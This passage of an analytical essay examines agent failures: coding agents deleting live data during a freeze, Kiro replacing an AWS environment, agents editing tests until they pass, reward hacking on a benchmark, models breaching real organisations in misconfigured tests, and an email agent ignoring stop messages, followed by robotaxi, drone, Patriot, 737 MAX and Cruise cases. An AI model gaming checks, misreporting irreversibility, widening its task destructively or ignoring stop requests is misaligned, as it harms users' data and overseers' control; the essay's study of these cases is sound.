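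The agent may no longer have had all the warnings about the freeze in its context when it made the deletion, although most accounts treat this as a clear case of an ignored instruction. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters against changes during the freeze, but The Register reports Lemkin's remark about eleven such warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his full prompts. He had been working with the agent for more than 100 hours, and compaction could have removed some of the warnings. The agent later wrote that it had acted "during an active code and action freeze", so the freeze was in its context by then, but Lemkin's angry questions might have put it back. The text of the session just before the deletion would show whether the warnings were still there.

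Missing information is a more ordinary explanation than deceit for the agent's false claim that the deletion was irreversible. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Lemkin did have access, and The Stack found that the quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

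Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true code freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects live data even when the model doesn't follow the user's instructions. The Stack considered "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project, which is a fair point about the extent of the harm but doesn't change how the deletion happened.

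### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a system, and it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee called this and another outage involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable".

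The sources also blamed permissions, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but worked without the approval that human work would normally need. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents, write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, and that the change went ahead without the two-person sign-off required for production changes.

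In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as "extremely limited", saying that it affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers inquired about it. In a further statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". It said that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

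Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is over which part of the company it affected.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. In both, an engineer had overly broad permissions, and Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But a person fixing a bug might not have done so, and Amazon's post doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose the deletion. If the sources are right about that, the agent caused the outage by choosing an action that the permissions allowed, and "coincidence" seems the wrong word. It would be a case of widened scope, since replacing a whole environment is far more than most people mean by fixing a bug.

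Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro and had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI tools weekly, while the sources are anonymous and may have disliked that target. Amazon has not released its internal report on the cause, which would presumably show what the engineer asked for and whether Kiro requested authorization.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the measure of success while missing its purpose. The hypothetical customer-retention agent that resorted to harassment is an example. Coding agents have more opportunities for it than most agents because their users and developers often measure success by automated tests.

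In ProgramBench, a benchmark that Salle and colleagues used in 2026, an agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes. An agent could get a perfect score by submitting the original in a thin wrapper, so the instructions forbid using the internet and copying, wrapping or deriving from the original. Salle and colleagues chose their two ProgramBench tasks partly because "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, is less frequent on them than on other tasks, which suggests that the written rules don't stop it altogether.

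This also happens in everyday work. In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that was supposed to fix code that failed its tests instead edited the tests until they passed. Zhong and colleagues classify these cases under wrong goals.

An agent that misreads a request can make the same edit as one that is gaming its specification. For example, a user might change what a program should do and then ask the agent to "get the tests passing". The old tests now check for the wrong results, so the user may want them rewritten. If the user wanted the code fixed instead, an agent that rewrites the tests has misread an ambiguous request, and one more sentence from the user would correct it. The extra sentence doesn't help much with specification gaming, because the agent's behaviour follows the score. One way to tell the two apart is to state the purpose of the task and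 run it again. If the agent no longer takes the shortcut, it had probably misread the request.

Compaction complicates this test. Late in a long run, an agent may wrap the original program because the summary dropped the rule against it, which is a different problem from breaking a rule that the model can still read. Anyone counting cheating in long tasks needs to check which rules were still in the context at that moment. The fictional people in Lemkin's database are also ambiguous. An agent that pursues the appearance of success might fill a table to make an unfinished app look finished, but without the prompts nobody can rule out that the agent thought the job included sample data.

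### Whether better models will solve this

The totals in the table above don't show whether better models would be enough. Zhong and colleagues found a cause in the model in 168 of 290 reports, which leaves 122 that a perfect model would apparently not have prevented. But the 290 include 83 weaknesses and 49 exploits, and all 122 could be among those. A model error could therefore have contributed to every one of the 158 confirmed incidents, so it makes more sense to examine the failures separately.

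Wrong tool use should shrink the most. The correct way to delete a file called "~" doesn't depend on what anybody wants, and a model can learn it from examples and error messages. Some of these errors persist because the agent can't see what its command did, and more skill won't fully make up for that. (When Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows agents the effects of each command, the agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks.)

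Ignored instructions should become rarer too, but they need to become very rare because a coding session can involve hundreds of commands. If a rule applies to 300 commands in a session and the model breaks it one time in a thousand, about one session in four will contain a violation, which is far too many if the rule bans deleting live data.

Zhong and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a better model alone can't solve the problem of lost instructions because the instruction is no longer there to follow. The model that does the work usually writes the summary as well, and Salle and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how many rules they drop. Larger context windows also make compaction less frequent, at least until users respond by assigning longer tasks. But the surrounding software can prevent much of the loss without any change to the model. Wang, Zhang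 and colleagues tested a separate component that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to every summary, and over 90% of the constraints survived.

An agent may pursue the wrong goal because it misunderstood the request or because the request was ambiguous. Deleting files that the user wanted archived is a misunderstanding, and stronger models will probably make that mistake less often. The earlier request to clear out old drafts is ambiguous, because only the user knows whose drafts are meant. A capable agent can guess well or ask, and asking is safer but gives up some of the autonomy that made the agent useful. Specification gaming may not decrease at all as models improve, because a more capable agent can find more ways to satisfy a measure, including ways that the people who wrote the rules never thought of. Reducing it depends at least as much on better measures as on better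 models.

When an agent widens the scope of its task, the damage depends most on its permissions. Better judgement would make an agent less likely to replace an environment to fix a bug, but its permissions determine how much it can destroy when its judgement fails. People also tend to give more access to agents that have proved capable, which could cancel out part of the gain from better judgement. Mandatory peer review, the safeguard Amazon added after the outage, would have required a second person to review Kiro's changes to the production system, whichever model Kiro was running.

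## Robots, cars and drones that misread their surroundings

A car or drone has to work out what is around it from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), usually while moving, whereas a coding agent can read a file exactly as it is. If the car or drone misreads its surroundings, it can carry out every later step correctly and still hit something.

### Operating conditions

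An agent's operating conditions are the situations its engineers designed and tested it for. Engineers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. California's regulations define it as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including the area, road types, speeds and weather.

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs the leading robotaxi service in the US. Its *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), filed with California's utilities commission, lists the conditions the state has approved for its cars. The approval covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless trips when there is widespread snow or ice on the road.

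A list like this names broad categories and leaves out most of what a car may meet within them. It includes a freeway at night in light rain, and read literally, it also includes the same freeway with two lanes coned off and police slowing traffic in the others.

According to the letter, a car that meets conditions outside its limits should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over somewhere safe. This only works if the car detects that it has left its operating conditions, so a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will keep driving.

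### Three ways to misread a road

A car can fail to detect something, such as a closed lane or a pedestrian. It can detect an object but misclassify it, for example by treating a drifting plastic bag as a rock. It can also classify the object correctly but choose the wrong response.

Wrong predictions are best grouped under misclassification, because an object's label implies how it will move. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier Waymo recall of cars that could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle.

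Self-driving cars sometimes respond wrongly to school buses they have detected. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Waymo cars that stopped for such a bus, or began to, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The cars that stopped had detected the bus and almost certainly recognized it as a school bus. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

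An autonomous car can also lose track of someone it has already detected. The same article describes a Waymo that followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Most human drivers would assume that the officer was still there. Waymo finished a software update for this problem on 6 November 2026 and filed a recall about two weeks later.

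The outcome alone rarely shows which failure occurred. A car that hits a pole may have failed to detect it, mistaken it for a shadow, or recognised it but misjudged the gap. Engineers may be able to tell which from the car's log if it records what the software detected, how it labelled each object and which manoeuvres it considered. They need to know because a new sensor won't help if the car already detects the pole.

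### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The car had therefore classified the hazard at least roughly correctly, but responded wrongly by driving on.

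A car can't treat every puddle as a flood, so it has to judge when the risk of deep water justifies stopping. Suppose the water is too deep with probability *p*, driving into deep water does harm *L*, and stopping for shallow water does harm *S*. Stopping is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *L*). If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1%.

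A car that detects possibly impassable water and drives on may have underestimated the probability that the water was impassable or weighed the risks badly. It may also have had no rule to stop when it detected such water. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank. It limits the defect to faster roads, where a stationary car is more likely to be hit from behind. That added risk might explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it, but this is a guess.

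In early May, a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. Setting the cars to stop more readily would prevent some accidents like the one in San Antonio but cause more stalls like this one, and only a better estimate of the water's depth would reduce both.

As a first remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the accident to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This limited when and where the cars drove but did not change how they responded to water. It was a sensible stopgap, but it depends on Waymo knowing in advance where water will collect. According to the filing, dated 6 May, the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA (2026) asked Waymo for an amended report describing it.

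### The closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 times Waymo cars entered construction zones in the spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo limited freeway driving there until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and reacted to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

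According to the filing, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car could recognise the zone but respond wrongly by entering it to avoid something else, while in the second it missed the zone or classed it wrongly. One passenger's account fits either cause. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a construction zone in May, said he could see signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up" (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

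In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked these zones above other freeway hazards, and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be inside one. Slowing down is a useful backup because a car that has entered a zone by mistake does less damage at low speed, but the car must still detect some sign of the zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

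Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that there were eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

These eleven entries show that the June software didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. The fleet grew between the two recalls, so a fair comparison would need the number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly in each period. Waymo also attributes the later entries to unusual circumstances. If those differed from the circumstances in May, the June software may have fixed the problem it was meant to fix but missed a related one.

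### California's freeway ban

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying they had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. It said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed earlier entries in May.

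The DMV cited three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the three cars of 9 November were probably a separate group. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles to get the ban lifted, so better detection alone wouldn't be enough.

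Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It stressed that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". A spokesperson described the two November recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company also says its cars have a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

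The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, eleven in a row would still pass without one about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). The dates also make it hard to call the entries "isolated", since five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day and all seven Bay Area entries on another. The crash record is a better argument for letting the cars drive in general, but it averages over all kinds of driving, so a car that is safer than a human driver on most roads can still be more dangerous to a crew repairing a freeway.

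In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), two outside experts supported the restriction. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, welcomed a stricter approach than regulators had taken before. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said driverless cars are still safer than human drivers. He added that such a car can identify everything on the road, but "many times, it can't understand context". This describes the flooded road and the school buses well, but it fits Phoenix less well because the cars there didn't recognise the signs.

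### Amazon's MK30 drones

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off in mid-air during testing in Oregon and fell from more than 200 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its statement of probable cause for the 16 December crash begins with "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

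DroneDJ (2025) explains that a software change had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and that in rain the lidar falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground. The software then stopped the propellers, as it was supposed to do after a landing. In the engineers' terms, the update introduced a fault that lay dormant until rain activated it. The error was the wrong altitude, and the failure was the shutdown.

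The older MK27 had a check that could have caught this. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, pressed in when it stood on something solid. A source quoted by Bloomberg said the MK27's software confirmed a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. UAS Vision's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Prior to Drone Crashes* repeats the claim. The MK30 had no squat switches.

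Suppose that rain has caused a false lidar reading, and that each of the two switches independently gives a false signal with probability *q*. The vote then fails only if at least one switch is also wrong, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², or roughly 2*q*. If each switch is wrong one time in 1,000, a false lidar reading would shut the drone down about one time in 500, instead of every time. The switches are a much stronger check than a second lidar would have been, because they work differently from the lidar and rain is unlikely to affect both.

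Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, offers a possible reason for dropping the switches. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, so it may have seemed to need fewer landing sensors. But the software could still register a false landing at any height and make the drone fall. That risk was a stronger reason to keep a second sensor than how often the drone landed.

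Later MK30 accidents involved real obstacles. Two of the drones hit a crane in October 2025, and another clipped an internet cable while taking off in Waco, Texas, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Most sensors have trouble detecting thin cables, so the Waco drone may have missed this one. The cause of the crane collisions is harder to determine without the drones' logs, because a drone can detect a large object and still misplace it on a map or mispredict where it will be.

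### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and shows the result to its crew. In both cases, the radar detected the aircraft, but the system classified it as a missile.

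According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident report, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its track matched the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were broad because they had to cover many types of missile. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, probably wasn't working. Some of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had little information beyond their own display.

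The crew had about a minute to decide. If the display was right, waiting could have killed them. The ministry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also concluded that if this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust its software.

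Having a person decide whether to fire added little protection in these conditions, because the crew had almost no information from outside the system with which to correct its label. Asking them to be more sceptical would also have been risky, since a crew that doubts every warning will sometimes wait too long to fire at a real missile. A working identification signal or a link to the wider air picture would have helped without that risk.

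### Real targets in a misconfigured test

Software agents can also mistake the setting they are in. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that the testers had misconfigured. Such tests are supposed to give a model mock targets in a closed environment, because actions that are harmless there can do real damage outside it.

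It is unclear from the breaches alone whether the models mistook the organisations for part of the test. If they did, the mistake resembles the Patriot's, since they misclassified their targets and then did what the test asked. If a model had clear evidence that a target was real and continued anyway, it chose the wrong response, and a better description of the test's boundaries might not have stopped it. The explanation may also differ between organisations. The text the models produced before each step would help settle this, but a controlled repeat would be more informative. Testers could give a model mock targets with and without signs that they belong to outsiders, and count how often it stops.

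### Why rare situations resist testing

Most of the situations described above are rare, so testing is likely to miss them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event on the road, each occurring once in ten million rides. About ten of them would come up in 100,000 test rides, and the other 990 or so would first appear with paying passengers on board.

A large fleet finds odd events faster, but still slowly. Waymo reported more than a million rides a month in a January 2026 letter. At a million rides, the fleet would encounter about 100 odd events in its first month. Even if engineers permanently fixed each kind of event the first time it appeared, about 30% of the kinds would remain undiscovered after a year (*e*^−1.2), and the fleet would still encounter about 30 odd events a month. This estimate assumes that all kinds are equally rare, but in reality some are rarer than others, so the last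 ones would take longer to find.

Ordinary conditions can also combine in unfamiliar ways. Ten features of a scene, such as the light, the weather and the type of road, with five possible values each, give nearly ten million combinations. Waymo's cars, for example, needed a particular response to water on a road with a 40 mph limit, though both conditions are common separately.

Engineers usually address this problem with simulation. They can test a flooded lane thousands of times in an afternoon, at different depths and speeds, without putting anyone at risk. Simulation works best when the software detects a scene correctly but responds badly, because engineers can give it a correct description of the scene and see what it does. It works less well for detection failures, because the simulated sensors have to go wrong in the same ways as real ones. The software that brought down the MK30s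 would have passed a simulation in which rain never disturbs the lidar.

A planned test covers only the hazards its planners have imagined, even if it is a physical test with real sensors. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test in February 2025 in which Amazon put a cart in an MK30 drone's delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above it. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, but it is much better to find a problem this way than during a delivery to a customer's garden.

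Fleet-wide updates are a stronger reply because they don't depend on anyone imagining the hazard in advance. When one human driver learns to stop at a flooded road, other drivers don't learn it too. But after a single car's mistake in San Antonio, Waymo changed the limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles on the same day.

However, a quick update can still be wrong. The June software reached every driverless Waymo within two weeks, but the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The school-bus violations also continued after an update, and an update caused the MK30 crashes. Engineers therefore have to test each fix in the rare situation that prompted it and in the ordinary situations it might affect, which brings back some of the original problem.

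Keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also prevents the encounters that would show whether a new version works. Waymo's freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel are a reasonable compromise, though the test cars will encounter unusual closures less often than the full fleet did.

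## When people cannot tell what the machine is doing, or cannot stop it

A specialist behind the wheel of a test car can prevent an accident only by noticing in time that the car is about to do something wrong and then taking control. Airline pilots had trouble with both tasks decades earlier, when computers took over much of the routine flying.

### Confusion in the cockpit

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the same setting can mean different things in different modes. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing or will do next. In typical aviation cases, according to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), the crew believe the flight guidance system is in one mode when it is in another, and so respond to it wrongly. Mode confusion is a leading explanation for the 1992 crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The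 crew may have dialled in a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that took the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots used the flight management system, a computer that flies a programmed route. They drew on pilots' experiences on real flights and a simulator experiment that tested how well pilots understood the system. Most of the difficulties arose because pilots lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand how the system worked. Earl Wiener, who had observed crews when airlines introduced cockpits with this system, found that pilots kept asking what it was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. Later lists of pilots' questions also included "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

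An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Mode confusion is a common cause, but a pilot who knows which mode is active can still be surprised if a sensor fails unnoticed. A pilot who mistakes one mode for another may also never be surprised, if the two modes happen to do the same thing on that flight.

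*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* raises the question of whether such problems are separate glitches that designers can patch or signs of something deeper. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests the problem is deeper, because the function that caused its two accidents was itself a patch.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

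On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had installed the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the plane's nose down, started when the crew retracted the flaps. Each activation could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could move it back with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch.

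The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the plane dived. Small shortfalls add up quickly, so a pilot who restores only 2 of the 2.5 degrees after each activation will be 3 degrees short after six.

The crew lacked important information. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, and the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on this plane. The previous flight's crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same problem and solved it by turning off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. But in their log entry they mentioned neither the switches nor the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column for most of the flight.

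That earlier flight shows that a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed. Boeing had relied on this, because pilots already had a procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. But that procedure described continuous movement, and MCAS paused whenever the pilots used their switch, so the problem seemed to have gone away. The NTSB (2019) also found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions left out the false warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

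By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had reminded crews about the cutout switches. The pilots used them. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer, which left only a hand-turned wheel, and at the plane's high speed they apparently couldn't turn it. Flight data indicate that they switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. (On the previous generation of 737s, one switch turned off automatic adjustment and left the pilots' electric control working.)

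Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but argued that the probable cause should also include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to reduce thrust. The NTSB has a point, since the extra speed made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. But this is a weak defence of the design, because the crew had to work out the problem within minutes while false warnings continued. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once per event.

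### Seeing, interrupting, taking over and undoing

The Ethiopian crew could stop MCAS but had trouble reversing what it had already done. People often use "control" to cover four different abilities: seeing what an agent is doing, interrupting it, taking over the job by hand from wherever the agent left it, and undoing the result. Taking over requires skills that may fade with disuse.

The Lion Air pilots had their hands on the controls throughout and could undo each MCAS activation, but they could not tell why the nose kept dropping. The switch on the control wheel let them interrupt MCAS for only seconds at a time.

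People have also been unable to see or stop what household and office agents were doing. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents, describe a German man whose Amazon Alexa began playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music ended only when police entered the flat and unplugged the device. In another case, a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had gone. A third agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not restore their place. That person had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

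Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a problem but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 were at high autonomy, compared with only about a third of all the incidents. The difference partly follows from the definition of high autonomy, since people are less involved at that level. The researchers also warn that their counts describe publicly reported cases and cannot be used to estimate how often each failure happens.

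### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent lost her instruction to wait for approval, could see what it was doing because OpenClaw, running on her Mac mini, was sending its commands to a chat on her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.

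At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in the post, which had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

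OpenClaw users could stop a run from the chat, but only with exact wording. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software had previously recognised only "/stop" and six single words, including "stop", "wait" and "abort", and that the word had to be the whole message. If Yue's version had the same list, none of her messages qualified, but her last one would have worked without the word "OPENCLAW". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her at the time that a plain "stop" was hard-coded.

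A message that doesn't match the list goes to the model as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the current version delivers such a message at the model's next step by default, but users can choose to hold messages until the run ends. It is unclear which happened to Yue's messages. If the model received them and carried on, it failed to follow an instruction. If the software held them back, the model had no new instruction to follow, and a better model would not have helped. A log of when each message reached the model would settle this.

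The developers reacted quickly. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the stop phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), and the current list covers all three of Yue's commands. This is an improvement, but no list can include everything a frightened person might type. Stopping at any message that contains "stop" would interfere with normal requests to an email assistant, such as "stop the newsletter". The current documentation no longer lists "wait", perhaps because people often type it in ordinary conversation.

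A stop button avoids the guesswork. OpenClaw's browser control panel already had one, according to the same code change, but Yue was using a chat on her phone. She could give the agent work and watch it from there, but she had to go to another room to stop it reliably.

Sources disagree on whether Yue could undo the deletions. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed and archived hundreds. The screenshot fits the second account better. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, and archived messages remain in the account, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them, though sorting them again would have taken time.

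### The Cruise accident

Stopping an agent is usually the cautious choice, but the way it stops can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her while trying to pull over safely. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Carrier Management (2024) summarises Exponent's sequence of events. The robotaxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. She fell mostly out of view of its lidar. The left wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

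The car could have stayed where it was, but its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the curb. The car moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

The manoeuvre was unnecessary. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, but a location error kept the software from recognising this, as CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* explains. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors and concluded that an alert human driver would have been aware of some kind of impact.

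According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the contractors who assisted Cruise's cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. They had no realistic chance to stop it. The car moved 20 feet, which takes 1.8 seconds at a steady 7.7 mph. Even if 7.7 mph was its top speed and it sped up and slowed down evenly, the movement took only about 3.5 seconds. A remote stop button would have been nearly useless, but a rule that the car must not move without permission would have left the decision to someone who could check the cameras first.

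Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's crisis team had to work out for itself, early on the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. It also reports that in early communications with some regulators, the company disclosed only that the car had stopped after the impact.

The investigation was not fully independent, since Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. Most of the technical findings are unflattering to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe. There is more reason to doubt the claim that the car could not have predicted the first collision. Cruise says the car "unavoidably struck" the woman, but *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided hitting her in several ways, and that its programming prevented it from recognising that another car was about to hit a pedestrian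 in the next lane. The two positions are partly compatible, because the software as built may have been unable to predict the collision, while better software, or a driver who slowed down on seeing someone in the road, might have avoided it.

### What a safe state requires

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing further harm. Cruise's software treated being stopped at the side of the road as a safe state, which is reasonable after a flat tyre or a scraped door. But with a person under the car, the only safe state was staying still until someone had checked.

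The Cruise robotaxi's software detected a pedestrian being hit just ahead, lost track of her, and then registered an impact. It should have assumed she was still nearby until it had evidence that she wasn't. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* proposes that the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or that a safety driver stay in the car while the technology is still in development.

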